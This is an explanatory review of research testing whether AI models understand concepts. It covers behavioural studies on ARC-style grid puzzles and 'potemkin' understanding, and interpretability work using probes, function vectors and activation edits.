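Much of this work uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only what people know from early childhood about things such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

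Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each of ten colours and 0 for black. Here is an invented puzzle in that format:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 2 2     0 0 0      4 4 4     0 0 0      6 6 6
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0
5 5 5  →  5 5 5      7 7 7  →  7 7 7      2 2 2  →  ?
0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0     0 0 0      0 0 0
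3 3 3     0 0 0      1 1 1     0 0 0      8 8 8
```

Most people would probably say that the top and bottom bars disappear, which leaves the bar of 2s. But in both examples the bar that stays also has the highest number, so a solver could fit them by keeping the highest number, which would leave the 8s in the test grid. If the middle bar of the test grid had been 9s, both rules would have given the same answer, and the score would not have shown which one the solver used.

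*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) argues that solving a single ARC puzzle is weak evidence that the solver has a concept. It introduces 160 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts. Eight concern position or comparison: above and below, centre, filled and not filled, horizontal and vertical, inside and outside, same and different, top and bottom in two dimensions, and top and bottom in three dimensions. The other eight are operations: cleaning up, completing a shape, copying, counting, extending to a boundary, extracting objects, moving to a boundary, and putting in order.

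Each concept has ten puzzles, and each puzzle has three test grids. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver must keep only objects of the same shape. In another, the solver must keep only lines with the same orientation. A third has a grid in two halves, and the solver must copy both halves if they are identical but only the left one if they are not. A shortcut for comparing outlines would not help with comparing orientations. Moskvichev and colleagues argued that a solver that got most or all of these varied puzzles right would probably have a rich understanding of the concept.

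In a 2023 experiment that allowed three guesses per test grid, people were right 91% of the time on average and GPT-4 19%. The program that won a 2020 competition on ARC was right 51% of the time. It searched through combinations of 142 grid operations that its programmer had written by hand.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Two years later, the best models matched people's scores. Beger and colleagues gave all 480 test grids to three reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With the grids as text, o3 got 77.1% right on its first attempt. People in the 2023 experiment, who saw the puzzles as images, got 73.0% right on theirs.

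The models also had to state the rule in words, and Beger and colleagues sorted these rules into three groups. Intended rules fit the examples and use the concept the designers had in mind, like "keep the middle bar". Unintended rules fit the examples without using that concept, like "keep the highest number". Incorrect rules do not fit the examples. The sorting took some judgement, but when four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

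The table covers the runs in which the models could also write and run Python code. The last three columns are shares of the correct grids.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (text) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (text) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (text) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% |
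| People (images) | 73.0% | 91.1% | 3.9% | 5.0% |

About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a rule other than the intended one, compared with 9% of people's. The figure for people excludes the 19% of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify.

One of Claude's unintended rules was for a puzzle in which the solver had to find the bottom shape in a pile of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule fits the examples because a partly covered shape has gaps, but it would wrongly pick a thin cross lying on top of a solid square. The three test grids could not expose this shortcut because the rule would have given the right answer on all of them.

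A model might also state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues found that, more than 90% of the time, the stated rule matched the grid the model produced, whether or not the grid was right. The stated rules are therefore reasonable evidence of how the models solved the puzzles, though the match does not show that the models used those rules to produce the grids.

With images, by contrast, the scores understated how often the models had found the intended rule. Without Python, o3 got 5.6% of the grids right. With Python, which let it use image-processing software, it got 29.2% right but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini got 5.8% right and stated the rule for 23.5%, and Claude got 6.9% right and stated it for 14.4%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Such visual errors affected about half of o3's answers and three-quarters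 of Gemini's.

Scores can also mislead on text problems. Claude and o3 each stated the intended rule for about 57% of the text problems, counting those where they gave the wrong grid, but o3's score was 21 points higher. Someone comparing their scores would have concluded that o3 grasped the concepts much better.

### A missing concept or a different one?

A model that states an unintended rule did not use the intended concept on that attempt. This is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the concept, because it may use the concept on the next attempt. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the test grids three times, a model's rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases. Across the four settings in which o3 received text, it stated the intended rule at least once for 86% of the 480 grids.

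There is stronger evidence that a model lacks a concept when it consistently fails to use it. For puzzles about top and bottom in three dimensions, 71% of the rules that fitted the examples were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all the concepts. Few of these unintended rules mentioned depth. But depth is hard to see in rows of digits, so the models might have done better if they could see images well.

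Some unintended rules may be the intended concept in other words. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini recoloured cells that touched a black region connected to the edge of the grid. A mathematician might well define the outside of a closed shape similarly, as the region from which one can reach the edge without crossing the shape, though Beger and colleagues count Gemini's rule as a substitute for the concept of containment. Claude's rule about gaps does differ from the concept of being underneath, because it gives wrong answers when the shapes change.

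The comparison with people has another weakness. People saw colours, which have no numerical order, so they could not have used a rule about the highest number. They might have used one if they had seen digits, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that they are disputing other researchers' use of high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction. This is a good answer to those researchers, but we still don't know how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

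### New puzzles

Beger and colleagues also tested in a small experiment whether practice with digits had inflated the scores. They replaced each digit with a punctuation mark (! for 0, ? for 1, and so on) and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on public ARC puzzles. Its accuracy in two runs fell from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. The marks carry the same information as the digits, so a solver that relied only on the intended rules should have done about as well with either.

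The likely reason is that the models trained on ARC puzzles in their usual format. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, note that o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on the public ARC training puzzles, and suspect that other leading models did too. But punctuation may also be harder for models to read as a grid. Asking the models to copy grids in both formats would help separate these explanations.

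*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) replaces the old puzzles with new ones generated by a program. The program combines a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. For example, it might draw a hollow rectangle with small markers in and around it, select the markers inside and colour them green. If it selects objects above a reference object instead, the puzzle is about above and below.

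Their dataset, ConceptARC-100, has 100 new puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, or 1,600 in all. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids. The researchers checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6.2% that had inconsistent rules or ambiguous examples. An independent annotator then matched each puzzle to one of the 16 concepts and chose the intended one 96.75% of the time.

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight reasoning models, and the best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right on average. The eight models averaged 31% on the new puzzles and 54% on the original ConceptARC, which had been public since 2023. Contamination could explain this gap, but the new puzzles could also be harder. The models ranked similarly on both sets, which would be a little surprising if the old scores depended mainly on how much each model had memorised.

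The results for counting suggest that puzzle design matters a lot. On the original puzzles, all three models that Beger and colleagues tested did better than people at counting. On the new ones, Qwen3.5-27B did worst on counting, getting only 33% right. Solvers of the original puzzles usually show the count as a separate bar, while solvers of the new ones must draw it as stripes over the existing grid. The two sets of puzzles were also given to different models, but a low score for "counting" may not mean that a model cannot count.

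Qwen3.5-27B got at least one test grid right for 93% of the puzzles but all ten right for only 23%. If it had either fully grasped or fully missed each rule, with the same overall accuracy, it would have got all ten right for about 63% of the puzzles. If it had instead made random slips at the same rate on every grid, that figure would have been only about 1%. The actual result falls between the two, so the model must have applied some rules reliably and partly understood or often misapplied many others.

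The researchers also trained two small networks from scratch on the examples in the new puzzles. The better one, VARC, got 17.6% of the test grids right after training on three examples per puzzle, and 77.4% after training on 24. The second score is higher than any language model's, but VARC had learned each rule from many more examples. The increase shows how much the number of examples matters, but it shows little about whether VARC could use a concept in a puzzle it had not practised.

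### Operations and concepts inside the models

Mondorf and colleagues then examined how the models represented the puzzles by recording a model's internal activity after it had read each puzzle's three examples. They measured how often the activity for one puzzle was closer to the activity for another with the same label than to the activity for one with a different label. This would happen 50% of the time if the activity were not grouped by that label.

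In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B with the clearest grouping, the figure was 73.4% when the labels were actions, such as recolouring or removing objects, and 64.5% when they were the intended concepts. In VARC, it was 86.2% for actions and 70.8% for concepts. A puzzle about recolouring objects inside a box would therefore tend to be closer to one about recolouring objects above a line than to one about removing objects from a box. When the researchers compared puzzles that looked alike, the figure for actions in Qwen3.5-27B fell only to 71.6%, so visual similarity explained little of this grouping.

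Half of the 16 concepts are operations, such as extending something to a boundary, so part of the grouping by concept may be grouping by action. The models may still have distinguished inside from outside even though they grouped puzzles only weakly by that concept. In VARC, for example, one cluster contained puzzles about expanding the edges of objects, and within it, puzzles about objects inside a container were separate from those about objects outside. The measurements are correlations, so they cannot establish whether the models used these groupings to solve the puzzles.

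All ten models were either open-weight language models, which anyone can download, or small networks trained for these puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues chose them so that others could repeat the work. The 63.48% is the best score in that group, and stronger closed models might do much better.

### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues varied what the model had to do with a concept, rather than the puzzle that contained it. Seven models defined 32 concepts correctly 94.2% of the time but often failed to use them. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then wrote lines that did not follow it and, when asked, recognised that its words did not rhyme. The researchers call such failures potemkins, after the Potemkin villages, which were said to be only façades.

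They make the idea precise with a function f, an interpretation of the concept, which labels each possible use of it as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and Fₕ is the set of all interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone, as described earlier, if a person who gets all of them right must understand the concept. In symbols, for every f in Fₕ,

f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S ⇒ f = f\*

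A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it gets every question in S right but interprets the concept wrongly, which is possible only if it misunderstands the concept in a way no person would.

In the experiment, the keystone was a correct definition. The potemkin rate is the proportion of other questions about a concept that a model gets wrong after defining it correctly:

potemkin rate = wrong answers / all answers

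For yes-or-no questions, the researchers double the error rate so that guessing gives a potemkin rate of 1. The error rate of roughly 27% in classification therefore becomes a potemkin rate of 0.55. This makes classification look harder than generating or editing examples, although the models made fewer errors on it.

The weakest part of the argument is the premise that a correct definition rules out every human misunderstanding. Teachers often meet students who can recite a definition they cannot apply, and Mancoridis and colleagues accept that one might also want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times. They therefore repeated the analysis with keystones that also required several correct classifications. Performance on ten further questions improved only modestly, but the models had to get all ten right, and a learner with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly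 would do that only about 35% of the time.

The researchers also did not give the same tasks to a human comparison group. They argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. The argument is convincing for a failure to rhyme, but less so for psychological biases. For those, the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might easily disagree with an expert about whether a particular post is an example of it.

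Mancoridis and colleagues also had models mark their own work. In one test, a model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged which it was. The researchers treated disagreement between the two as incoherence. In another test, a model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and marked the answers. The researchers treated disagreement in this test as a lower bound on the potemkin rate.

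The two measures ranked the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest incoherence scores, 0.64 and 0.61, but two of the three lowest potemkin rates in the second test, 0.46 and 0.36. OpenAI's o3-mini had the lowest incoherence score, 0.03, and a potemkin rate of 0.66. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two measures was about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but two good measures of how well models grasp concepts should have agreed much more closely.

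### Five uses of a new rule

A model can learn the definition of a sonnet from its training text, but it has to work out the rule of a new ARC puzzle. Beger, Yi and Mitchell therefore used ARC to test whether models can define a rule and use it. In their benchmark, PotARCin, a model must write a program that serves as its definition of the rule. It must also judge whether five pairs of grids follow the rule, create a new pair, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

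Five models from early 2026 attempted 400 public ARC puzzles. On the standard task of producing the test grid, they were right between 63% and 89% of the time. They passed all five of the other tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, even though they had probably trained on puzzles from this set. A model's standard score also did not reliably predict how often it passed all five. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest standard score, 63.4%, but passed all five on 38.6% of the puzzles, while MiniMax M2.5 had a standard score of 72.9% and passed all five on only 20.6%.

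Some of the drop is simple arithmetic, since a model that independently passed each test 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time. To find out whether using different tests exposed anything more, Beger, Yi and Mitchell took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five. Running each of the five tests once more exposed at least one failure 25.5% of the time, while running a single test five times did so 20.2% of the time. The difference was statistically significant, but it almost disappeared when they left out the test of creating a new pair, at 15.0% against 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability rather than an inability to use the rule in a particular way.

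The researchers also looked at cases in which a model wrote a correct program but made a mistake on another test. On the public puzzles, the mistaken answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. Low agreement is partly expected, because a wrong answer must disagree with a program that is right about the same grids. But the result shows that most of these mistakes did not come from consistently applying a slightly wrong rule.

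On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. At least one colleague of each puzzle's author had solved it, but no group of ordinary people took the tests. Most of the models also had little time to reason. The low scores therefore reflect unfamiliar rules, harder puzzles and limited reasoning, and we cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Agreement with one's own answers

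Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the idea of having models judge their own work to 491 concepts and ten models, most of them newer. In each test, a model produces something with a certain property and then judges, in a separate prompt, whether it has that property. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, and then tries to answer it. The researchers adjust the rate of agreement for guessing:

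adjusted agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Guessing would score 0, and perfect agreement would score 1. Models averaged 0.89 when they had to give a valid example of a concept, but 0.67 when they had to give an invalid one.

High agreement across tests fits a consistent misunderstanding of a concept just as well as a correct understanding. Someone with the wrong syllable count for a haiku, for example, will write faulty haiku and approve every one of them. Disagreement is evidence that a model does not apply the concept consistently.

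Mancoridis and Hitzig found a possible case of this in medicine. Models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the mistakes that doctors had identified in earlier model answers, even after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). The evidence is limited because the relationship held only across the ten models. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The relationship was also much weaker without one test, in which models had to give a correct answer with an incomplete reason. Some models may tend to approve whatever answer they are shown, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this from real consistency.

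### Current scores on ARC

Models have improved quickly on ARC, so the failures of o3 or GPT-4o don't establish the limits of current systems. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of grid puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry in the ARC Prize Foundation's 2026 competition scored 91.25% on its private test, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal.

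In the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, a model can carry forward only the notes it selects. An adapted set-up also preserves its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in the adapted one. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%. Faisal notes that it did so only in the adapted set-up.

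OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change had already tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. No leading model had got past the first level of one game in the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could retain its reasoning. Its earlier failure was therefore poor evidence that it could not work out the rules.

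GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed that the model described how each game worked in compact logical rules, using a shorthand it had developed for the purpose. Sorting those rules the way Beger and colleagues sorted o3's would show how often they match the rules the designers intended.

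## Looking inside the network

A model's statement of its own rule is still behavioural evidence, and the model may have reached its answer in some other way. Researchers can check by recording and changing the network's internal activity.

Suppose a network correctly gives the number after 6 and the letter after f. Researchers might be able to decode from its activity whether a question asks for the next item or the previous one. They might also find that changing that part of the activity changes the answer, which would show that the network uses this information. Or they might find that one component does the same thing for both letters and numbers.

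A network may not use the information that researchers can decode from its activity to produce its answers. For example, shadows affect the activity of a network that names animals in photographs, so that activity might reveal the time of day even if the network ignores the time when it names an animal. Even information that the network does use may serve only one task. A network could have one mechanism for counting up and a separate one for moving along the alphabet. Since a concept is supposed to serve many purposes, only evidence that the network reuses the same information across tasks bears directly on whether it has one.

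The grouping of ARC puzzles by action inside Qwen3.5-27B is evidence that the action can be decoded from the network's internal activity. The experiments that erased items' ranks from networks provide evidence that the networks used this information. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes a similar distinction, arguing that a unit represents a concept only if it becomes active along with the concept and plays the concept's functional role.

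### Probes and control tasks

Researchers train a probing classifier, or probe, to predict some property of the input from a network's activity. (The inductive bias probe is a different test that uses only a network's guesses.) A probe that can tell nouns from verbs does not necessarily show that the network represents parts of speech, because the probe is itself a learner. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that identifies the word "walk" and has memorised that it is a verb, so it needs no information about the word's role in the sentence.

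*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. The table gives results for probes trained on the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

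| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes did equally well on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as easily. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

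Critics have objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the task for every word in the training data, so it hardly resembles a task in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probe read a network with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. These are good reasons not to treat selectivity as an exact measure, but the original warning still applies. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as the baseline for judging a probe.

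Finding the region that a concept occupies can be just as inconclusive. *Capsule Lens* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2026) fitted a simple shape around a network's activity for 50 examples of each concept. On average, the shapes contained about 94% of new examples. But in a test with equal numbers of images with and without a given object, only 50% to 55% of the images inside the region contained the object. A prototype theorist would want the region to exclude non-examples as well. The fit was probably loose because each shape had to stretch to include its most unusual example.

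### Unit tests for concepts

In 2022, Lovering and Pavlick wrote unit tests for Fodor's theory of concepts, borrowing the term for software tests that each check one part of a program. Fodor required concepts to act as causes and effects in the mind, to apply to things in the world, and to be parts of thoughts and of other concepts. He also held that people learn many of their concepts and can share them. Lovering and Pavlick did not test learning, since few people doubt that networks learn.

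They generated images of 18 classes with invented names. Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two edges (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, had clean-edged ovals in a horizontal layout. They tested five image networks, three of which had already been trained on large collections of other images. They used linear read-outs of each network's activity to identify the class and detect the separate features. To remove a feature, they deleted the direction in the activity that best distinguished its values.

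| Test | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Names depend on the visible features | About 98% correct |
| Same type | A detector for "vertical" also works on classes it was not trained on | About 75% correct after training on one class per feature, higher after more |
| Modular | After the removal of layout, shape and edge remain detectable | Largely passed |
| Causal | After the removal of layout, classes that differ only in layout become indistinguishable | All five networks failed |

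The networks failed the causal test. Removing layout from their activity stopped the detector from finding it, but the read-out that named the class could still distinguish horizontal ovals from vertical ones, so the activity must also have carried the information in another form. The detector's success had shown that layout could be decoded, but not that naming a dax depended on what it detected.

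Lovering and Pavlick suggest that the networks might represent "horizontal ovals" as a unit as well as representing its parts. The removal may also have been incomplete, because their method deleted only one direction at a time and could find only linear information. Deleting more directions damaged all the features, including those it should have spared. As with a failure in behaviour, the failure could therefore be due to the network or to the method used to test it.

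### Parts and their roles

The features of a dax have no order, so these tests did not cover concepts whose arrangement matters. A network that merely added up vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs" could not distinguish cats chasing dogs from dogs chasing cats. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed that networks instead combine each word with its role:

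E = W(∑ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a vector for a word and rᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W and b stretch and shift the total.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to networks' activity, replaced the real activity with the equation's output, and checked whether the later stages still gave the right answer. In ten networks that reversed lists of letters, the substitute worked at least 99.98% of the time when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, but it worked poorly when every letter had the same role. In networks trained to put lists in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter, a single role for all the letters was enough.

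McCoy and colleagues also edited the representations inside a large language model. In the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" from describing the subject to describing the object, and the model behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". An equation fitted to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject also worked for sentences in which it was. This is direct evidence of reuse, because the same vector for "scientist" worked in a new role.

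The researchers chose the possible roles themselves, and a successful fit does not establish that the network uses exactly those roles. The equation also does not explain how the network produces such representations. Still, the result is much closer to what Fodor required than a successful probe is. It would not have troubled him, because, as Woydt and colleagues recount, he and Pylyshyn accepted that a neural network might implement a system of symbols and thought that the network's internal states would then be irrelevant to psychology.

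### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, big: small". In 2023 two groups found that a model condenses such examples into a vector that researchers can insert into another prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted one as follows:

1. They gave the model many prompts with examples of one task, such as finding opposites, and averaged the output of each attention head at the end of the prompt.
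2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from step 1 and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They repeated this for every head over many tasks, chose the heads with the largest average effect, and added together those heads' averages for the task. The sum is the function vector.

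In GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, they built each vector from 10 of the 448 attention heads. They tested a vector by adding it to the model's activity about a third of the way through the layers while the model processed a single word without examples. This raised accuracy across six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, counting only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", adding the vector raised how often the model answered with the opposite of x from 0.3% to 67.7%.

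Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used a similar method and kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy that models had with examples. When the prompt's examples turned verbs into the past tense but the vector came from a task of adding "-ing", the model added "-ing" 95% of the time. This is strong evidence that such vectors can control which task a model performs.

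Getting a model to perform a task by inserting a vector is weaker evidence that the vector contains a concept. Todd and colleagues found that a function vector triggers a procedure that later layers carry out, so it works somewhat like the learned vector that served as a new name for Paris. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, inserting one may be more like showing the model a blended example than giving it a rule.

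If the vectors stood for concepts that combine freely, adding and subtracting them should produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues tried this with lists:

capital of the last country = last item + capital of the first country − first item

With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it received ten examples of the combined task. Not all tasks combine this way. The same method produced the opposite of the last word only 7% of the time, compared with 25% from examples.

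### Function vectors across formats

A concept of oppositeness should not depend on whether a question is multiple-choice. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extracted function vectors for seven relations, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, from open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In four models with up to 72 billion weights, the vectors for a given relation from open questions were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions.

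The researchers then looked for heads whose activity was similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They called the sum of these heads' outputs a concept vector. The top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models.

The vectors were compared on prompts that mixed English opposites with French translations. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to complete "salty" and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. For each opposites vector, the table lists the output whose probability rose most when the vector was inserted.

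| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vectors evidently encoded the format as well as the relation. The concept vectors look much more like a concept of oppositeness, but they had hardly any effect in prompts without examples. When the researchers moved the outputs of single heads between formats, the top concept-vector heads were never among those with the largest effects on the answer. The models therefore had a representation of oppositeness that was stable across formats, but their answers do not seem to have normally come from it.

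Some function-vector heads mattered in every format, even though their outputs differed. Whether the model reused anything across formats therefore depends on whether we count the heads or their outputs. Opiełka and colleagues looked only for heads that represented all seven relations, so they may have missed heads that specialise in one.

The most influential heads also differ depending on whether a task is stated or shown through examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared the top 20 heads for each method. The two sets shared seven heads in the smaller Llama models they focused on and four in the larger ones. A person who is told "name the capital" and one who works it out from examples presumably end up with the same idea, though nobody has shown that their brains represent it in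 the same way.

Arithmetic provides better evidence of reuse. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a small set of neurons that three Llama models used for sums, whether they were written as symbols, word problems or Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, the researchers copied those neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the failures.

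But the two problems had the same answer, and the neurons were in later layers, starting at about the point where a probe could already decode that answer. Copying their activity may have transferred the answer rather than the operation. Earlier work also found that such neurons respond to patterns like "the result lies in this range". A network can therefore reuse a shortcut in several formats, as it can a concept.

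### From integers to letters

In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) made it much harder to explain success by a copied answer. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and three sets of 16 items: the integers from 0 to 15, the letters from a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. The operations were successor (the next item), predecessor (the previous item) and reflection, which swaps the first item with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. The order wraps around, so the successor of 15 is 0 and the successor of p is a.

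For the number 3, Shan recorded the model's activity h when it had to find the predecessor and when it had to find the successor, and took the difference:

Δ(3) = h(predecessor, 3) − h(successor, 3)

Shan then asked the network for the successor of the letter i and added Δ(3) to the activity in the same layer. Without this addition, the network answers j. If Δ(3) carries the change from successor to predecessor, adding it should shift probability from j to h, the predecessor of i. Copying the answers for 3 would not produce h, because those answers were 2 and 4, which correspond to c and e when a counts as 0. Each number had its own difference, which Shan added when asking about the letter five places after the one matching that number.

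The measure of success was

recovery = (M after the change − M for successor) / (M for predecessor − M for successor)

where M is log P(h) − log P(j). Recovery is 0 if adding the difference does nothing, and 1 if it has as much effect as asking for the predecessor. As controls, Shan added the difference for another change of operation, random vectors of the same length, and four kinds of change that should have no effect.

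| What Shan added | Integers to letters | Letters to integers |
|---|---|---|
| Successor-to-predecessor difference | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Difference for another change of operation | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Random vectors (average) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Changes that should do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The random vectors rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would produce the same effect. The wrong differences are more troubling because, averaged over the two directions, they had about half the effect of the right one. Part of the effect may therefore come from something less specific, such as a signal to stop giving the successor.

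This was the only one of 36 planned transfers to pass twice. The 36 came from combining two ways of wording the question, three pairs of sets and six changes of operation. Shan ran the experiment on one group of inputs and then on another kept aside. A transfer qualified for testing only if the model answered at least 14 of 16 ordinary questions correctly for each operation in each set. In the first run, 12 transfers qualified and five passed. In the second, six qualified and three passed. The table lists the six that qualified in the second run.

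| Sets and wording | Change of operation | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers and letters, detailed wording | Successor to predecessor | Passed | Passed |
| Integers and letters, detailed wording | Predecessor to successor | Passed | Failed |
| Integers and letters, brief wording | Successor to predecessor | Did not pass | Passed |
| Integers and letters, brief wording | Predecessor to successor | Did not pass | Failed |
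| Binary strings and integers, brief wording | Successor to reflection | Did not pass | Passed |
| Binary strings and integers, brief wording | Reflection to successor | Passed | Failed |

Shan could not test most of the other 30 candidates because the model did too poorly on the ordinary questions, so they are not evidence against transfer. No transfer between binary strings and letters qualified in the second run. The standard was also strict, since each transfer had to pass 12 comparisons and a correction for all 36 candidates. With the detailed wording, the change from predecessor to successor narrowly missed that standard (corrected p = 0.097).

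In the second run, every change away from successor passed and every change back to it failed. If the network had a single, reusable contrast between next and previous, changes in both directions should pass about equally often. But two of the changes back had passed in the first run, so the pattern may be due to chance.

Shan repeated the successful transfer with different software and got the same numbers. This is a useful check on the code, but it adds little evidence about the model, because the model and layers were the same. The experiment shows that part of an operation can move from numbers to letters in one model, under one wording. Numbers and letters are also an easy pair, because people label lists with both and the model's training data surely included many such lists.

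### How far a reused component goes

Someone who understands "next" can apply it to an order they learned a minute ago. They know that one step forward and one step back returns them to where they started, and that the last person in a queue has nobody behind them. Shan did not test whether the operations undo each other or combine, and none of the three sets had a last item, because each wrapped round. The component that passed could lack all of this knowledge.

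Further experiments could test these uses one at a time, for example by adding the successor difference twice to see whether the answer moves two places, or by trying it on an ordering that the model has only just read. But these methods require access to a model's weights, so outsiders have used them mainly on open models. They also cannot settle how many uses a component must support to count as a concept, because accounts of concepts differ on that.
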